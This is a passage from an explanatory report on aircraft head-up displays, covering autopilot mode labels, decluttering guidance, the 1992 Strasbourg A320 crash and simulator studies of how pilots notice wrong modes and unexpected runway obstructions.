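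The pilot watches for disagreement among the display's indications. When all is well, the flight path vector is on the touchdown zone, and the guidance cue is inside the vector symbol. The airspeed is on target, and the energy cue is level with the vector's wing. The labels show that the autopilot is following both beams and that the flare mode is armed, and there are no flags.

| What the pilot sees | What may be wrong | What exposes it |
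|---|---|---|
| The guidance cue is centred, but the vector is not on the touchdown zone | The automation is following a faulty signal or the wrong path | The vector and the view outside |
| The guidance cue stays well away from the vector | The autopilot is off or cannot follow the guidance | The guidance cue and the engagement label |
| The airspeed is on target, but the energy cue is below the wing | There is too little thrust, and the speed is about to drop | The energy cue |
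| The path and speed are normal, but the flare mode is not armed | The aircraft will not raise its nose before touchdown | The mode label |
| Everything looks normal, but there is a message that two altitude sensors disagree | One pilot's display, or the autopilot, may be using a wrong height | The alert |

The top row applies only when the pilot can see the runway. Crews often use automatic landing because of fog, and if the runway appears at 100 feet, the pilot has about eight seconds to compare it with the vector. Until the runway appears, the pilot must rely on the independent path data. A computer-drawn runway symbol would not help if its position came from the same faulty source.

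The third row describes Asiana 214 at 500 feet. With the engines at idle, an energy cue would have been below the wing even though the airspeed was right. The pilot could have seen that the aircraft was slowing down without knowing what HOLD meant. But the cue is normally below the wing while an aircraft slows to its landing speed, as this one had been doing for several miles. It would have indicated a problem only when the aircraft reached its target speed and kept slowing. The pilot would still have had to notice that moment and realise that he had to add power himself.

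The problem in the fourth row is the hardest to catch. An aircraft with no flare mode armed can fly a perfect approach, with no clue in its path or speed, until it is 50 feet up, about four seconds from the ground at this rate of descent. In the VNAV ALT problem, the aircraft likewise cruised normally until it failed to descend. A flight path vector shows a mode's effects only as they happen, so the pilot still needs the label to anticipate later ones.

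### Mode changes on a one-colour display

The pilot may not notice when the label changes, even if it is in the forward view. If the autopilot changes from VNAV PTH to VNAV ALT, only the last three letters are different. The FAA's circular advises designers not to rely on a change of text alone to attract attention to events such as mode changes. Designers can, for instance, add a box around the label or make it blink. The circular suggests blinking between 0.8 and 4 times a second. If the blinking can last more than about ten seconds, the pilot should be able to cancel it, because blinking is distracting and loses its effect when overused.

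This is a sensible minimum, but Boeing pilots missed many mode changes even when a green box highlighted them. Making the label blink more noticeably may not solve this on a head-up display, because the label is close to the runway lights the pilot is trying to find.

Colour normally helps pilots tell modes and alerts apart. For panel displays, the FAA recommends green for active modes, white or cyan for armed ones, amber for cautions and red for warnings. On a display that is entirely green, pilots have to tell an armed mode from an active one by its position or some other feature, and alerts have to stand out through size, brightness, position, boxes or flashing.

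The UK authority thought this ruled out the L382J's displays as primary instruments. It argued that a pilot needs contrasting colours or shades for sky and ground to recover from an unusual attitude, such as a steep bank with the nose down, and that limits and warnings need red. The FAA replied that shape, size and location can also distinguish information, and that cross-hatching can mark a dangerous range of speeds. It had already flight-tested one-colour displays with extra symbols for unusual attitudes and found them good enough. It acknowledged that many pilots might prefer to look down at the colour display in an unusual attitude, and it required the two displays to be compatible so that pilots could switch quickly.

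The later circular's appendix is mainly about compatibility between the head-up display and the panel. The same information should have the same name, units and relative position on both, so that a pilot who looks from one to the other does not have to reinterpret it. For example, if a box marks a newly active mode on the panel, a box should also mark it on the head-up display.

The circular also says that a pilot's head-up and head-down displays should take their flight data from the same sensors, and IFALPA agrees. This prevents confusing differences between them, but means that looking down is not an independent check. If an airspeed sensor is wrong, both displays will show the same wrong speed. To catch the error, the pilot has to compare them with the other pilot's instruments or a standby instrument, or rely on an automatic comparison to raise an alert.

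The loss of guidance is sometimes the important event, but Sarter and Woods found that pilots could take minutes to notice a missing glideslope indication. A team of certification specialists, whose conclusions the European regulator EASA has published, agreed that the pilot must know immediately when guidance fails during an instrument approach. But they decided not to require a warning-level alert, the most urgent kind. They thought it would seriously distract a pilot who could already see the runway and no longer needed the guidance.

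### Complete or uncluttered

IFALPA's position paper lists the minimum information a head-up display should show. This includes airspeed, altitude, heading, vertical speed, attitude, the vertical path, the flight path vector, flight guidance, the aircraft's energy state, the FMA, and alerts for hazards such as terrain and wind shear. IFALPA also warns that symbols can hide lights, traffic and other objects outside, especially at night or in rain, and asks for a way to remove some of the symbols.

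Clutter on a head-up display makes information slower to find, as it does on a panel, but it also covers the outside view that the display is meant to preserve. Each item on IFALPA's list is easy to justify by itself, but together they can obscure the runway.

Replacing scales with digits saves space. The FAA has accepted displays that show airspeed and altitude only as digits during a precision approach, provided that the crew gets a clear warning if it strays outside set limits and then abandons the landing. But digits make trends harder to see. At 500 feet on the Asiana approach, a digital readout would have shown a reassuring 137 knots. A scale with a target mark, or an energy cue, takes up more of the view but would have shown more of the problem.

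Another way is to let the pilot or the system remove symbols, which is called decluttering. This can remove something the pilot is relying on, such as a message that the airspeed still on display is doubtful. A draft of Change 1 to the FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* says that decluttering should not remove failure messages, flags or comparison alerts for essential flight information from a pilot's main primary flight display or primary flight reference while the related indication is still there. The new sentence does not mention head-up displays. It might still cover some of them, because the 2014 circular treats a head-up display with primary flight information as a de facto primary flight display while the pilot is using it.

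The FAA issued the draft on 9 July 2026 and took comments until 6 August, according to ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a monthly list from a trade association for aircraft repair firms. By late November the draft was no longer on the FAA's web page of *Draft Advisory Circulars Open for Comment*, but the FAA does not appear to have published a final version. The 2014 text therefore still seems to apply, and it recommends decluttering but does not include this safeguard.

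The 2014 circular says that the modes should be on the head-up display itself. In 1997 the FAA had allowed the L382J's current mode to appear either on the display or close beside it, if it was equally conspicuous there. Mode labels are tempting to cut because they are text, do not line up with anything outside, and do not change for most of an approach.

IFALPA also wants the mode labels on the head-up display, but it says training should still cover awareness of the correct autopilot modes because the display shows limited information. A pilot who is comfortable with a head-up display has less reason to look down. If the display shows only some of the mode information, that pilot may know less about the automation than one who has to keep checking the panel. Leaving out the labels to keep the view clear would therefore be a mistake on an aircraft where the pilot supervises an autopilot.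 The vertical speed readout seems a better candidate for removal, because the position of the flight path vector already shows some of that information.

### What the other pilot sees

When an aircraft has only one head-up display, the pilot flying looks through it and the pilot monitoring watches the panel, including engine indications and alerts that may not appear on the head-up display. This division of labour is useful, but the pilots see different information. The pilot monitoring may have to infer from the descent rate that the flight path vector has dropped short of the runway, and may not know if the head-up display is in the wrong mode or has a fault.

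The FAA says that the panel should show the pilot monitoring the head-up display's current mode, reference data and alerts, using the same terms as the head-up display. The scales on the two displays should also be similar enough for the pilot monitoring to judge how well the pilot flying is following the path. IFALPA suggests copying the head-up display's image or symbols onto a screen that the pilot monitoring can see. That would be particularly useful when the head-up display includes an infrared picture of the runway, since the pilot monitoring would otherwise be unable to check what the pilot flying claims to see.

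IFALPA would much rather give both pilots a head-up display. Each could then check the path against the real runway, and either could take over without adjusting to a different display. But both may look through the glass at once, leaving nobody watching the panel. The UK authority wanted to ban pilots from using both displays at once on the L382J, arguing that the displays were so compelling that pilots would stop scanning their other instruments. Researchers call this fixation on one source of information attentional tunnelling.

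The FAA answered in 1997 that it did not have enough data to support that claim, and that scanning the instruments is a basic part of a pilot's job. In its more cautious 2014 circular, the FAA acknowledges that two pilots using head-up displays might miss an alert that would be obvious to someone looking at the panel. It expects a manufacturer that installs two displays to explain which pilot will look down at the instruments and how often, and to provide another way to get the pilots' attention if neither is watching the instruments all the time.

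## Tests of whether displays reveal a wrong mode

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had briefed a final descent at 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could hold either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet a minute. The pilot set both with the same knob and read both in the same small window. The window showed vertical speeds without their last two digits, so -33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at that rate, about four times the correct one, and flew into a mountain, killing 87 people.

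The captain's head-up display did not show the autopilot's modes. The crash led researchers to test whether pilots would notice a wrong mode while using a display like his.

### The Strasbourg crash

The settings for flight path angle (FPA) and vertical speed (VS) looked almost the same. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident, the angle would have appeared as -3.3 and the vertical speed as -33, differing only by a decimal point. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, describe them as identical. The pilot had to tell them apart by the small letters beside the number, FPA or VS.

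One button changed both the vertical mode and how the autopilot steered. It paired vertical speed with heading mode, which points the nose in a chosen direction, and flight path angle with track mode, which keeps the aircraft moving in a chosen direction over the ground. The airline's procedure was to press the button before turning towards the runway. But an air traffic controller was giving the crew headings to fly, which are easier to follow in heading mode. That may be why the captain delayed the change, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

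He may then have forgotten to press the button, or pressed a different one. Or he may have meant to stay in vertical speed mode and dialled in 3.3 out of habit, because he had just said it in the briefing. The Commission of Investigation judged a mistake of this kind "quite probable" and a fault in the selector "very improbable", but could not establish the cause with certainty (*Direct Causes of the Accident*, 2022, republished by the FAA).

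The crew had just under a minute to notice the wrong mode. The needle on the vertical speed indicator turned amber at the end of its scale and stayed there until impact. The captain saw the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes, which addressed a symptom, not the cause. About 16 seconds before impact he said they would have to watch the descent, but he did not intervene. Both pilots were concentrating on bringing the aircraft back from the left of its approach track.

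The investigators blamed poor cross-checking between the pilots. They also thought the instruments were adequate for normal flight but not good at alerting a crew to an error it had made. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain.

The head-up display came on about five and a half minutes before impact, but nobody knows how much the captain used it. He changed the format of the navigation display on his panel three times in the last three minutes, so he was not looking only through the head-up display. The crash therefore doesn't show that the head-up display distracted him, or that mode labels on it would have prevented the crash.

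Airbus later changed the selector window to show all four digits of a vertical speed, so the same setting would now appear as -3300. Flight International reported that a French court eventually acquitted six people of criminal charges over the crash, including Airbus's former chief engineer, whom prosecutors had charged over the aircraft's design.

Besides wanting a clearer selector, the investigators asked Airbus to put the target angle or vertical speed on the main flight display, where the pilot checks what the aircraft is doing. This request appears in the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (2022), another republished chapter. The investigators also pointed out that the crew had a detailed map of their position from above but no side view of their descent, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on the map. They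 made no recommendation about the head-up display.

### A mode error staged in a simulator

Two other crews had made a similar mistake and survived. Johnson and Pritchett describe approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 in which the pilots wanted a three-degree descent but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. At Gatwick, a ground proximity warning alerted the crew. The San Diego crew descended well below their permitted altitude but noticed in time to pull up.

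Johnson and Pritchett, then at MIT, staged the same error in a simulator to find out how long pilots would take to notice it and what would alert them to it. The 12 participants were working airline pilots who averaged 9,800 flying hours. Each pilot looked through head-up symbols at a simulated outside view. The symbols included the horizon, a flight path vector and a number for the vertical speed, but no mode labels. Those were on a second screen to the right, along with the selector window and other panel instruments.

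The experimenters misled the pilots to keep their attention on the head-up display and the view outside. They said the study was about landing in poor visibility, and that they were interested in the point at which each pilot saw the runway and took over from the autopilot. The pilots called out the autopilot settings they wanted, and an experimenter acting as the other pilot typed them in.

The first three approaches went normally. On the fourth, the pilot asked for a flight path angle as before, but the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed, so a request for 3.2 degrees produced a descent of 3,200 feet a minute. As at Strasbourg, there was no ground proximity warning.

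One pilot saw at once on the head-up display that the nose had dropped too far, and asked the experimenter to correct the mode. Another took over by hand after the aircraft had descended about 1,500 feet. Six took over after about 2,800 feet, when they were only 500 feet above the ground. At 3,200 feet a minute, that is about nine seconds from impact. The other four did not take over, and the aircraft hit the ground. (Johnson and Pritchett's summary says that seven pilots acted at 500 feet, but that would make 13 pilots in all.)

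Only the pilot who noticed at once identified the wrong mode. The seven who took over by hand were reacting to the steep descent and planned to look for its cause once the aircraft was stable. That order is sensible, but most of them started too late.

### What the pilots noticed

All 12 pilots commented on the high descent rate during the approach, although most were late to act. Of the eight who acted, five said the descent rate was their strongest reason for doing so. Two named the appearance of the head-up display, where the nose symbol had dropped below the flight path vector, and one named the rising airspeed.

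Several pilots compared the descent rate with a limit, such as 1,000 feet a minute close to the ground. Others used the rule of thumb that the descent rate in feet a minute should be about five times the ground speed in knots. At 140 knots the rule gives 700 feet a minute, close to the 740 that the flight path formula gives for a three-degree descent. Either check would have shown that a descent of 3,200 feet a minute was too fast.

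Many of the pilots were nevertheless reluctant to act. They believed the autopilot was holding the angle they had asked for, and some concluded that this angle must require a very steep descent. Some asked for speed brakes, much as the Strasbourg captain had used his, or for a slightly shallower angle. The shallower angle would hardly have helped, because in vertical speed mode a request for 2.8 degrees would have produced a descent of 2,800 feet a minute. Their responses fit the sensemaking account of automation surprise.

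Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, both after they had acted. The pilots said the labels did not stand out because they were head-down and looked much the same in both modes.

Another symbol, a readout of the aircraft's height, appeared on the head-up display at 500 feet above the ground. Only one pilot mentioned it afterwards, but most of those who acted late did so soon after it appeared. A new symbol in their forward view may have prompted them to act without their realising it. They were also close to the ground by then, so they may have been about to act anyway.

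The experiment is a reason not to rely on the flight path vector alone. These pilots were in cloud until they were 1,500 feet above the ground, so at first they could compare the vector only with the scale of angles on the display, not with the runway. In the established descent, the vector was about eight degrees below the horizon instead of 3.2, which should have been obvious, but only two pilots acted in time.

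Six pilots suggested putting mode labels or graphical cues on the head-up display, although three worried about clutter. Johnson and Pritchett proposed showing the autopilot's target beside the actual value, as cockpit displays already did for altitude and airspeed. This would help because the target would have appeared at 3,200 on the vertical speed scale, when the pilot expected it at 3.2 on the scale of angles. The target and actual value would still have matched, since the autopilot was doing what its settings required.

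Every pilot in the experiment had a head-up display, so the results cannot show whether the display made the error easier or harder to catch. None had flown an A320 or any aircraft with a head-up display, and they had little training in flight path angle mode. Pilots used to the equipment would probably have done better. The experimenter in the other seat had caused the error, so the pilots had no real colleague to help them. Two trained pilots working together should catch the error sooner, although the two at Strasbourg did not.

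### Moving and marking the mode labels

If pilots don't notice the mode labels because the labels are head-down, one solution is to raise them. Li, White and colleagues (2016), in *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes on flight mode*, moved the FMA from the main flight display to the glareshield, the ledge just below the windshield. This is the nearest test of raising the labels, although it still doesn't use a head-up display.

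Participants flew a two-and-a-half-minute approach in a Boeing 747 simulator. A researcher switched on a mode label during the flight and later changed it, and participants were supposed to call out what they saw. Most of the 25 participants were engineers or private pilots, and only three were commercial pilots. The researchers discarded the eye-tracking data from six participants, which left data from nine people who had the labels in the usual place and ten who had them on the glareshield.

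The two groups looked at the labels about equally often. Each look lasted 0.28 seconds on average with the glareshield labels and 0.34 seconds with the usual ones. Li and colleagues call this difference significant in one passage and a trend in another. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the groups were so small and people varied so much.

A shorter look at a label may mean that the label is easier to read or that the person took in less of it. Li and colleagues concluded that moving the labels could improve situation awareness, but they did not report how many mode changes each group caught. They noticed that some people called out changes correctly while hardly looking at the labels, perhaps because they saw the changes out of the corner of an eye. This is another reason to count detections rather than infer them from eye movements.

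A different approach puts the information where pilots already look. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, explain how much work it takes to tell from a Boeing 777's mode labels whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot must read the autothrottle label and know that some labels, including HOLD, mean the autothrottle is not controlling the speed. If it is not, the pilot must read the vertical mode label, work out whether that mode controls speed through pitch, and then check that the autopilot is on.

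Their display replaces all this with a green border around each reading (airspeed, altitude or heading) that the automation is controlling. On Asiana flight 214, the airspeed would have had no border once the autopilot was off and the autothrottle was in HOLD, so the pilot could have seen that he had to control it himself. But he would have had to notice that the border was missing, and pilots can be slow to notice when something disappears from a display.

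An early experiment tested the borders with 12 pilots and eight aerospace professionals. With the borders, participants took shorter looks at the display and rated their workload lower. Their pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, did not change significantly. The ordinary display also seemed to work well enough when participants had little else to do. The researchers did not report how many mode changes participants noticed.

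In the 2020 experiment, twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flying experience watched recordings of a Boeing 777 approaching Gatwick. They had to call out each of several unusual mode changes made by the automation. They also had to call out every change of 10 knots in airspeed and 100 feet in altitude, a task meant to keep them busy. On average, they called out 3.5 mode changes with the ordinary display and 4.8 with the green borders. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding with the borders.

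The finding that participants missed fewer changes is better evidence than gaze or workload. But calling out a change is easier than recognising that a mode is wrong. The researchers told participants to report changes in the labels and put less emphasis on what the modes meant. The participants also watched a recording in which changes were frequent, whereas a pilot may watch a real autopilot for an hour without seeing one. The nine Boeing 747 pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing might well have called out that label correctly.

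### Showing the descent from the side

The Strasbourg investigators had asked for a better picture of the vertical flight path. At MIT, Vakil built such a display and tested whether it helped pilots catch problems (*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, 1996). Just below the navigation map, it showed a side view of the flight, with the programmed path and a green line for the path the aircraft would actually follow. A strip along the top showed the current and upcoming modes, and the display marked where each change would happen. For example, if a climb was so steep that the aircraft would become too slow, the green line bent where the autopilot would change mode to protect the airspeed.

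Eight airline pilots experienced with highly automated cockpits watched a series of short flights while Vakil operated the autopilot. They pressed a button and spoke up whenever they saw a problem. They also had to keep a moving bar centred on the screen, so they could not only watch the instruments.

Each pilot met seven kinds of problem twice, once with the side view and once without it. The second version used a different location, different altitudes and different waypoints to make it harder to recognise. Half the pilots had the side view first. Nothing went wrong in a third of the flights, so the pilots could not assume there was always something to find.

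| The problem | Average result with the side view | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A climb is too steep, and the autopilot will change mode to stop the aircraft getting too slow | Pilots spoke up 61 seconds sooner | 95% |
| A descent is too steep, and the autopilot will change mode to stop the aircraft getting too fast | 40 seconds sooner | 95% |
| The glideslope signal fails, and the autopilot changes to vertical speed mode | 17 seconds sooner | 80% |
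| A tailwind pushes the aircraft off its programmed path, and the mode changes | 5 seconds sooner | Not significant |
| The crew extend the flaps too early, and the aircraft starts to climb | 1 second later | Not significant |
| The aircraft does not level off at the selected altitude | 46 feet less deviation from the altitude | Not significant |
| The other pilot sets the wrong altitude | 117 feet more deviation from the altitude | Not significant |

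The side view clearly helped only in the two cases where it could predict a mode change long before it happened. Pilots could see in advance that the mode would change and that the aircraft would miss its altitude restriction. Without the side view, they had to watch the airspeed creep towards a limit and work out when it would get there.

The side view made little difference when another display already showed the problem clearly. When the aircraft failed to level off, pilots saw it on the altitude scale. When Vakil dialled in the wrong altitude, some pilots were watching the selector as it happened. The tailwind case is harder to explain, because the side view also predicted the consequences, but only one pilot seemed to use the prediction. Vakil thought the others might not have had enough experience with that part of the automation.

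Vakil also rated how well the pilots understood each problem. The pooled ratings were higher with the side view, at the 90% confidence level. In the glideslope case, though, one pilot with the side view noticed the mode change and called for the crew to abandon the landing. That pilot did not realise that the aircraft was heading for the ground short of the runway, although the line on the display was pointing there.

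Eight volunteers are a small sample, and pilots who volunteer to test a new display may be more interested in it than most. But Vakil measured when the eight pilots detected a problem, in addition to collecting their self-ratings.

A side view might have helped at Strasbourg, because Vakil's prototype put it just below the navigation map, where the pilots were already looking. A descent of 3,300 feet a minute would have appeared as a green line falling far below the proper path. But the prototype did not show terrain, so the mountain would have been missing. Three-quarters of the pilots who tested it asked for terrain to be added. The prototype was also a panel display. A head-up display shows a forward view, so adding a side view would cover part of the scene outside, although it could show a short prediction of the path ahead.

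### Answering alerts through a head-up display

The pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment were new to head-up displays. In *Pilots' Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 12 pilots who had used them for an average of 1,375 hours. In a full-motion A320 simulator in Shanghai, each pilot dealt with a wind shear warning close to the ground, an engine fire and a landing gear fault, both with a head-up display and with the panel alone.

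| | With the head-up display | With the panel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to wind shear | 3.56 seconds | 3.61 seconds |
| Time to respond to the engine fire | 3.98 seconds | 3.57 seconds |
| Time to respond to the gear fault | 5.42 seconds | 4.69 seconds |
| Error in nose angle when climbing away from wind shear | 2.67 degrees | 3.37 degrees |
| Error in descent angle after the engine fire | 1.22 degrees | 1.89 degrees |

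The pilots flew more accurately with the head-up display, but they responded 0.4 seconds more slowly to the engine fire and 0.7 seconds more slowly to the gear fault. They responded to wind shear about equally fast with and without the display. Zheng and colleagues plausibly attribute the delays to the pilots having to move their heads and shift their attention to the panel, where the details of the fire and gear alerts appeared. The wind shear warning appeared on the head-up display.

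The paper is inconsistent about workload. According to its abstract, pilots had a lower workload with the head-up display except in the engine fire, but in the detailed results the engine fire was the only scenario with a significant reduction, from 44.8 to 36.5 on a 100-point scale. The detailed results are more plausible, because after the fire the pilots had to fly the approach by hand, and a head-up display is particularly useful for that. In the other two scenarios the automation handled most of the task, and the display made no significant difference to how hard the pilots found it.

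All 12 pilots used the panel alone in the morning and the head-up display in the afternoon, so practice could have improved their flying in the afternoon and tiredness could have slowed their responses. The statistical analysis also treated the two sets of results as if they came from different pilots. The differences in response time only just reached significance, so the experiment should be repeated with the order of the displays varied.

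Even if the delays of less than a second are real, they are short compared with those in the MIT experiment, where most pilots let a wrong mode continue for thousands of feet. The two experiments also tested different things, since an engine fire sets off a bell and a message naming the problem, and pilots have practised what to do, whereas a mode label usually changes silently and the pilot has to work out that it is wrong. If a head-up display slows the response to an alert on the panel even slightly, it might make a silent change there much easier to miss, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that.

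### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to directly compare how well pilots detect a wrong mode with and without the FMA on a head-up display. IFALPA's recommendation to put the FMA there is a reasonable precaution, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors it would catch.

Such an experiment could use Johnson and Pritchett's hidden error with pilots who know the aircraft and its head-up display. Some would fly with the panel alone, some with a head-up display without mode labels, and some with the labels added. A fourth group could also have a predicted path, which Vakil's results suggest may help more than text. The researchers would need to record separately when each pilot noticed a problem, whether the pilot identified the mode, and how much height was left. In the MIT simulator, all 12 pilots remarked on the steep descent, but only one identified the mode.

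## What head-up displays gain and cost in attention

Plenty of evidence, dating back to at least 1980, shows what pilots notice when they use a head-up display, although there is no direct test of mode labels. Pilots usually notice things sooner with the display than with the instrument panel alone. The main exception is an event they had no reason to expect, such as another aircraft on the runway.

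### An aircraft on the runway

*Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) describes a NASA experiment in which eight airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator, in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. The pilots followed the approach path more accurately with the head-up display. But when an aircraft unexpectedly blocked the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond when using the display and 1.75 seconds without it. An aircraft at 140 knots travels about 560 feet in the extra 2.4 seconds. Two of the eight pilots never saw the obstruction when using the head-up display.

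This is the standard example of attentional tunnelling, in which a pilot looks at a display for longer than the situation warrants and neglects something that matters. Wickens and Yeh (2018) explain in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the FAA, that looking at a display for a long time is not tunnelling in itself. A pilot in thick cloud, for example, has nothing to see outside and should be watching the instruments.

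Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, mention a similar case outside simulators, in which a military pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. The accident report listed the head-up display as a contributing factor, because it was too bright and crowded with symbols and had probably held the pilot's attention.

Fischer and colleagues tested only eight pilots, and their displays differed in more than position. The head-up display had modern flight path symbols focused at a distance, while the panel had conventional instruments that the pilots had to refocus to read. Either difference might have affected the results. Long (1994), in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, removed both by showing 32 pilots the same symbols at the same optical distance, either head-up or head-down. With the head-up display, the pilots generally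 flew the path more accurately and shifted from the instruments to the outside view sooner. However, they were slower to respond when a wide-body jet unexpectedly taxied onto the runway during one approach. Laying the symbols over the scene therefore seems to have caused at least part of the delay.

### Four influences on what a pilot notices

The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who worked on many of these experiments, and his colleagues distinguish four influences: how far the pilot has to look, how cluttered the view is, how the eye groups objects, and where the pilot chooses to direct attention.

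A head-up display's most obvious advantage is that it reduces scanning. Long describes an earlier experiment that measured how the effort of checking two things grows with the angle between them. People could take in both without moving their eyes if the two lay within an area about 6 degrees across. Beyond that, they had to move their eyes, but a longer eye movement took hardly more effort than a short one. At about 22 degrees they began to move their heads as well, and the effort rose steadily from there. In one training simulator, Long measured 24 degrees between the outside view and the main attitude instrument on the panel. A head-up display in that cockpit would save the pilot a head movement, and for some symbols an eye movement too.

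Clutter works against this. Wickens and Ververs studied both effects in simulated cruise flight, where pilots had to spot other aircraft and respond to new headings, speeds and altitudes on the display. In their first experiment, 20 pilots spotted aircraft better with the head-up display but generally noticed new instructions better on the panel, probably because the panel had higher contrast. In clear or partly cloudy weather, the head-up symbols were at most 1.35 times as bright as the view behind them, while the panel symbols were at least 80 times as bright as their black background.

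When the researchers made the contrast equal in a second experiment, pilots noticed both kinds of event better with the head-up display. Extra symbols made both harder to notice, whether the display was head-up or head-down. Dimming the extra symbols reduced their interference with spotting aircraft, so designers who do not want to remove information completely could dim it instead.

Before people attend to anything in detail, their visual system sorts what they see into groups of things that look alike or move together. Head-up symbols are usually all green, and most of them stay still on the glass while the ground moves behind them. They also face the pilot squarely, while the runway lies flat and stretches into the distance. So the pilot is likely to see the symbols as one group and the world as another. If people can attend to only one group at a time, a pilot can look straight through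 the symbols at an aircraft and not notice it.

Where pilots direct their attention depends on how often something changes and how much it matters. A pilot who has made hundreds of landings without finding an aircraft on the runway has little reason to look for one. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) pooled results from 26 studies of how pilots responded to rare events, nearly all in simulators. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the aircraft when the event was their first surprise in the study, but only 23% of later ones. All the events were clearly visible, so the pilots' expectations probably explain much of the difference.

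### Switching between symbols and scene

McCann, Foyle and Johnston (1993), in *Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays*, tested the grouping explanation with 20 undergraduates. They watched a simple runway approach on a computer screen, with light blue symbols over a light yellow runway. A three-letter cue appeared either among the symbols or on the runway. The students then looked for a target, which was among the symbols if the cue was IFR (instrument flight rules) and on the runway if it was VFR (visual flight rules).

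A quarter of a second later, shapes appeared in both places. The student had to find the relevant target and press one key to continue the landing if it was a diamond, or another to abandon the landing if it was a stop sign. If people can attend to the symbols and the scene together, it should not matter whether the cue and the target are in the same group.

Students responded 63 milliseconds more slowly to a target among the symbols if the cue had been on the runway, and 148 milliseconds more slowly to a target on the runway if the cue had been among the symbols. Switching attention from the symbols to the outside world therefore caused the longer delay, and a pilot looking at the symbols has to make that switch to notice an obstruction.

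The experiment also tested whether students were ignoring the other group. On half the trials, the irrelevant target called for the opposite response, such as a stop sign on the runway when the relevant target was a diamond among the symbols. This slowed students by 33 milliseconds when they had to switch groups, but made almost no difference when they did not. Students who stayed with one group had apparently shut out the other, even though it was right in front of them. This pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in the response times but was significant in the error rates.

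In 148 milliseconds, a plane flying at 140 knots travels only about 35 feet. The extra delay in the NASA runway experiment was 16 times as long. McCann and colleagues argue that switching attention would take longer in a real cockpit, since their students were not flying and knew that half the trials would require a switch. That is plausible, but slow switching cannot explain why the two pilots never saw the aircraft. They may never have switched their attention to the runway. If so, giving pilots a reason to switch would help more than making switching faster.

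### Pooling the experiments

Individual experiments on surprise are usually small, because a researcher can truly surprise each pilot only once. In *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000) therefore combined all the studies they could find (22, according to Wickens and Yeh) that showed equivalent information head-up and head-down. People did better with a head-up display on most tasks, but not in following a path during cruise or detecting events on final approach. On final approach, they did worse with the head-up display only when the event was completely unexpected. Conformal symbols produced better results than non-conformal ones.

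Hooey and colleagues looked only at rare events, so their results show the drawback more clearly. Six of their studies compared flying with and without a head-up display.

| Rare events that pilots missed | With a head-up display | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 39% | 31% |
| Events outside the aircraft | 36% | 27% |
| Events on the instrument panel | 46% | 51% (difference not significant) |

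Pilots missed more than a quarter of outside events even with a panel display, and about nine more in every hundred with a head-up display. Many of the pilots in the wider collection of studies were flying alone in simulated light aircraft. A two-pilot airline crew would presumably miss fewer.

Wickens and Yeh conclude that the advantages of head-up displays far outweigh the disadvantages, and that training is probably a better way to address the disadvantages than changing the design. This seems right for everyday flying. But a small improvement in path-following on every approach is hard to weigh against missing an aircraft on a runway, which could kill hundreds of people, and the average effect across 22 studies does not show how to weigh them. Wickens also worked on both of the pooled analyses and several of the experiments they include, so these sources are less independent than they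 may appear.

Tunnelling also occurs with panel displays. Wickens and Yeh describe seven experiments with a "highway in the sky", a picture of the planned route as a path through the air, on a panel display that also showed the terrain. Pilots followed their route more accurately with it, but missed 52% of unexpected hazards outside, such as a blimp, compared with 28% with conventional instruments. Designers of displays that predict what the autopilot will do face a similar risk, because a picture of the path ahead may be the easiest way to understand the automation but also the hardest to look away from.

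In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) combined 82 results from 17 studies that compared overlaid displays, such as head-mounted ones, with separate displays, such as tablets. People were faster with the overlay, and no less accurate, when a task required them to combine information from the display and the real world, but they were more accurate with separate displays when they had to concentrate on only one of the two.

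Checking whether the flight path vector lies on the touchdown zone requires combining information from the display and the outside scene, so the vector should be overlaid on the scene. Reading a mode label mostly requires concentrating on the display. Based on these results, a designer has less reason to put the label over the runway, though placing it nearby may still help.

### Symbols that belong to the scene

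If people separate the symbols from the world because the two move differently, making them move together should help. Scene-linked symbols appear to be part of the world and move with it. Some outline real objects, such as a runway, and so are also conformal. Others have no real counterpart, such as an imaginary billboard beside the runway that shows the airspeed and grows larger as the aircraft approaches.

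In *Effects of Scene-Linked Symbology on Flight Performance*, NASA researchers Shelden, Foyle and McCann (1997) tested the idea with a simple task. They asked 14 men to fly a simulated aircraft at 100 feet, in turbulence, along a winding trail of small pyramids on the ground. Sometimes the screen showed no altitude reading, and sometimes it showed one in a fixed place, as on an ordinary head-up display. In the scene-linked version, altitude readings lay at intervals along the trail, so the participants flew over them.

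Both kinds of reading helped participants hold their altitude. But they followed the trail slightly worse with the fixed reading than with no reading, though this difference fell just short of significance. The scene-linked readings helped them follow the trail better than they did with no reading.

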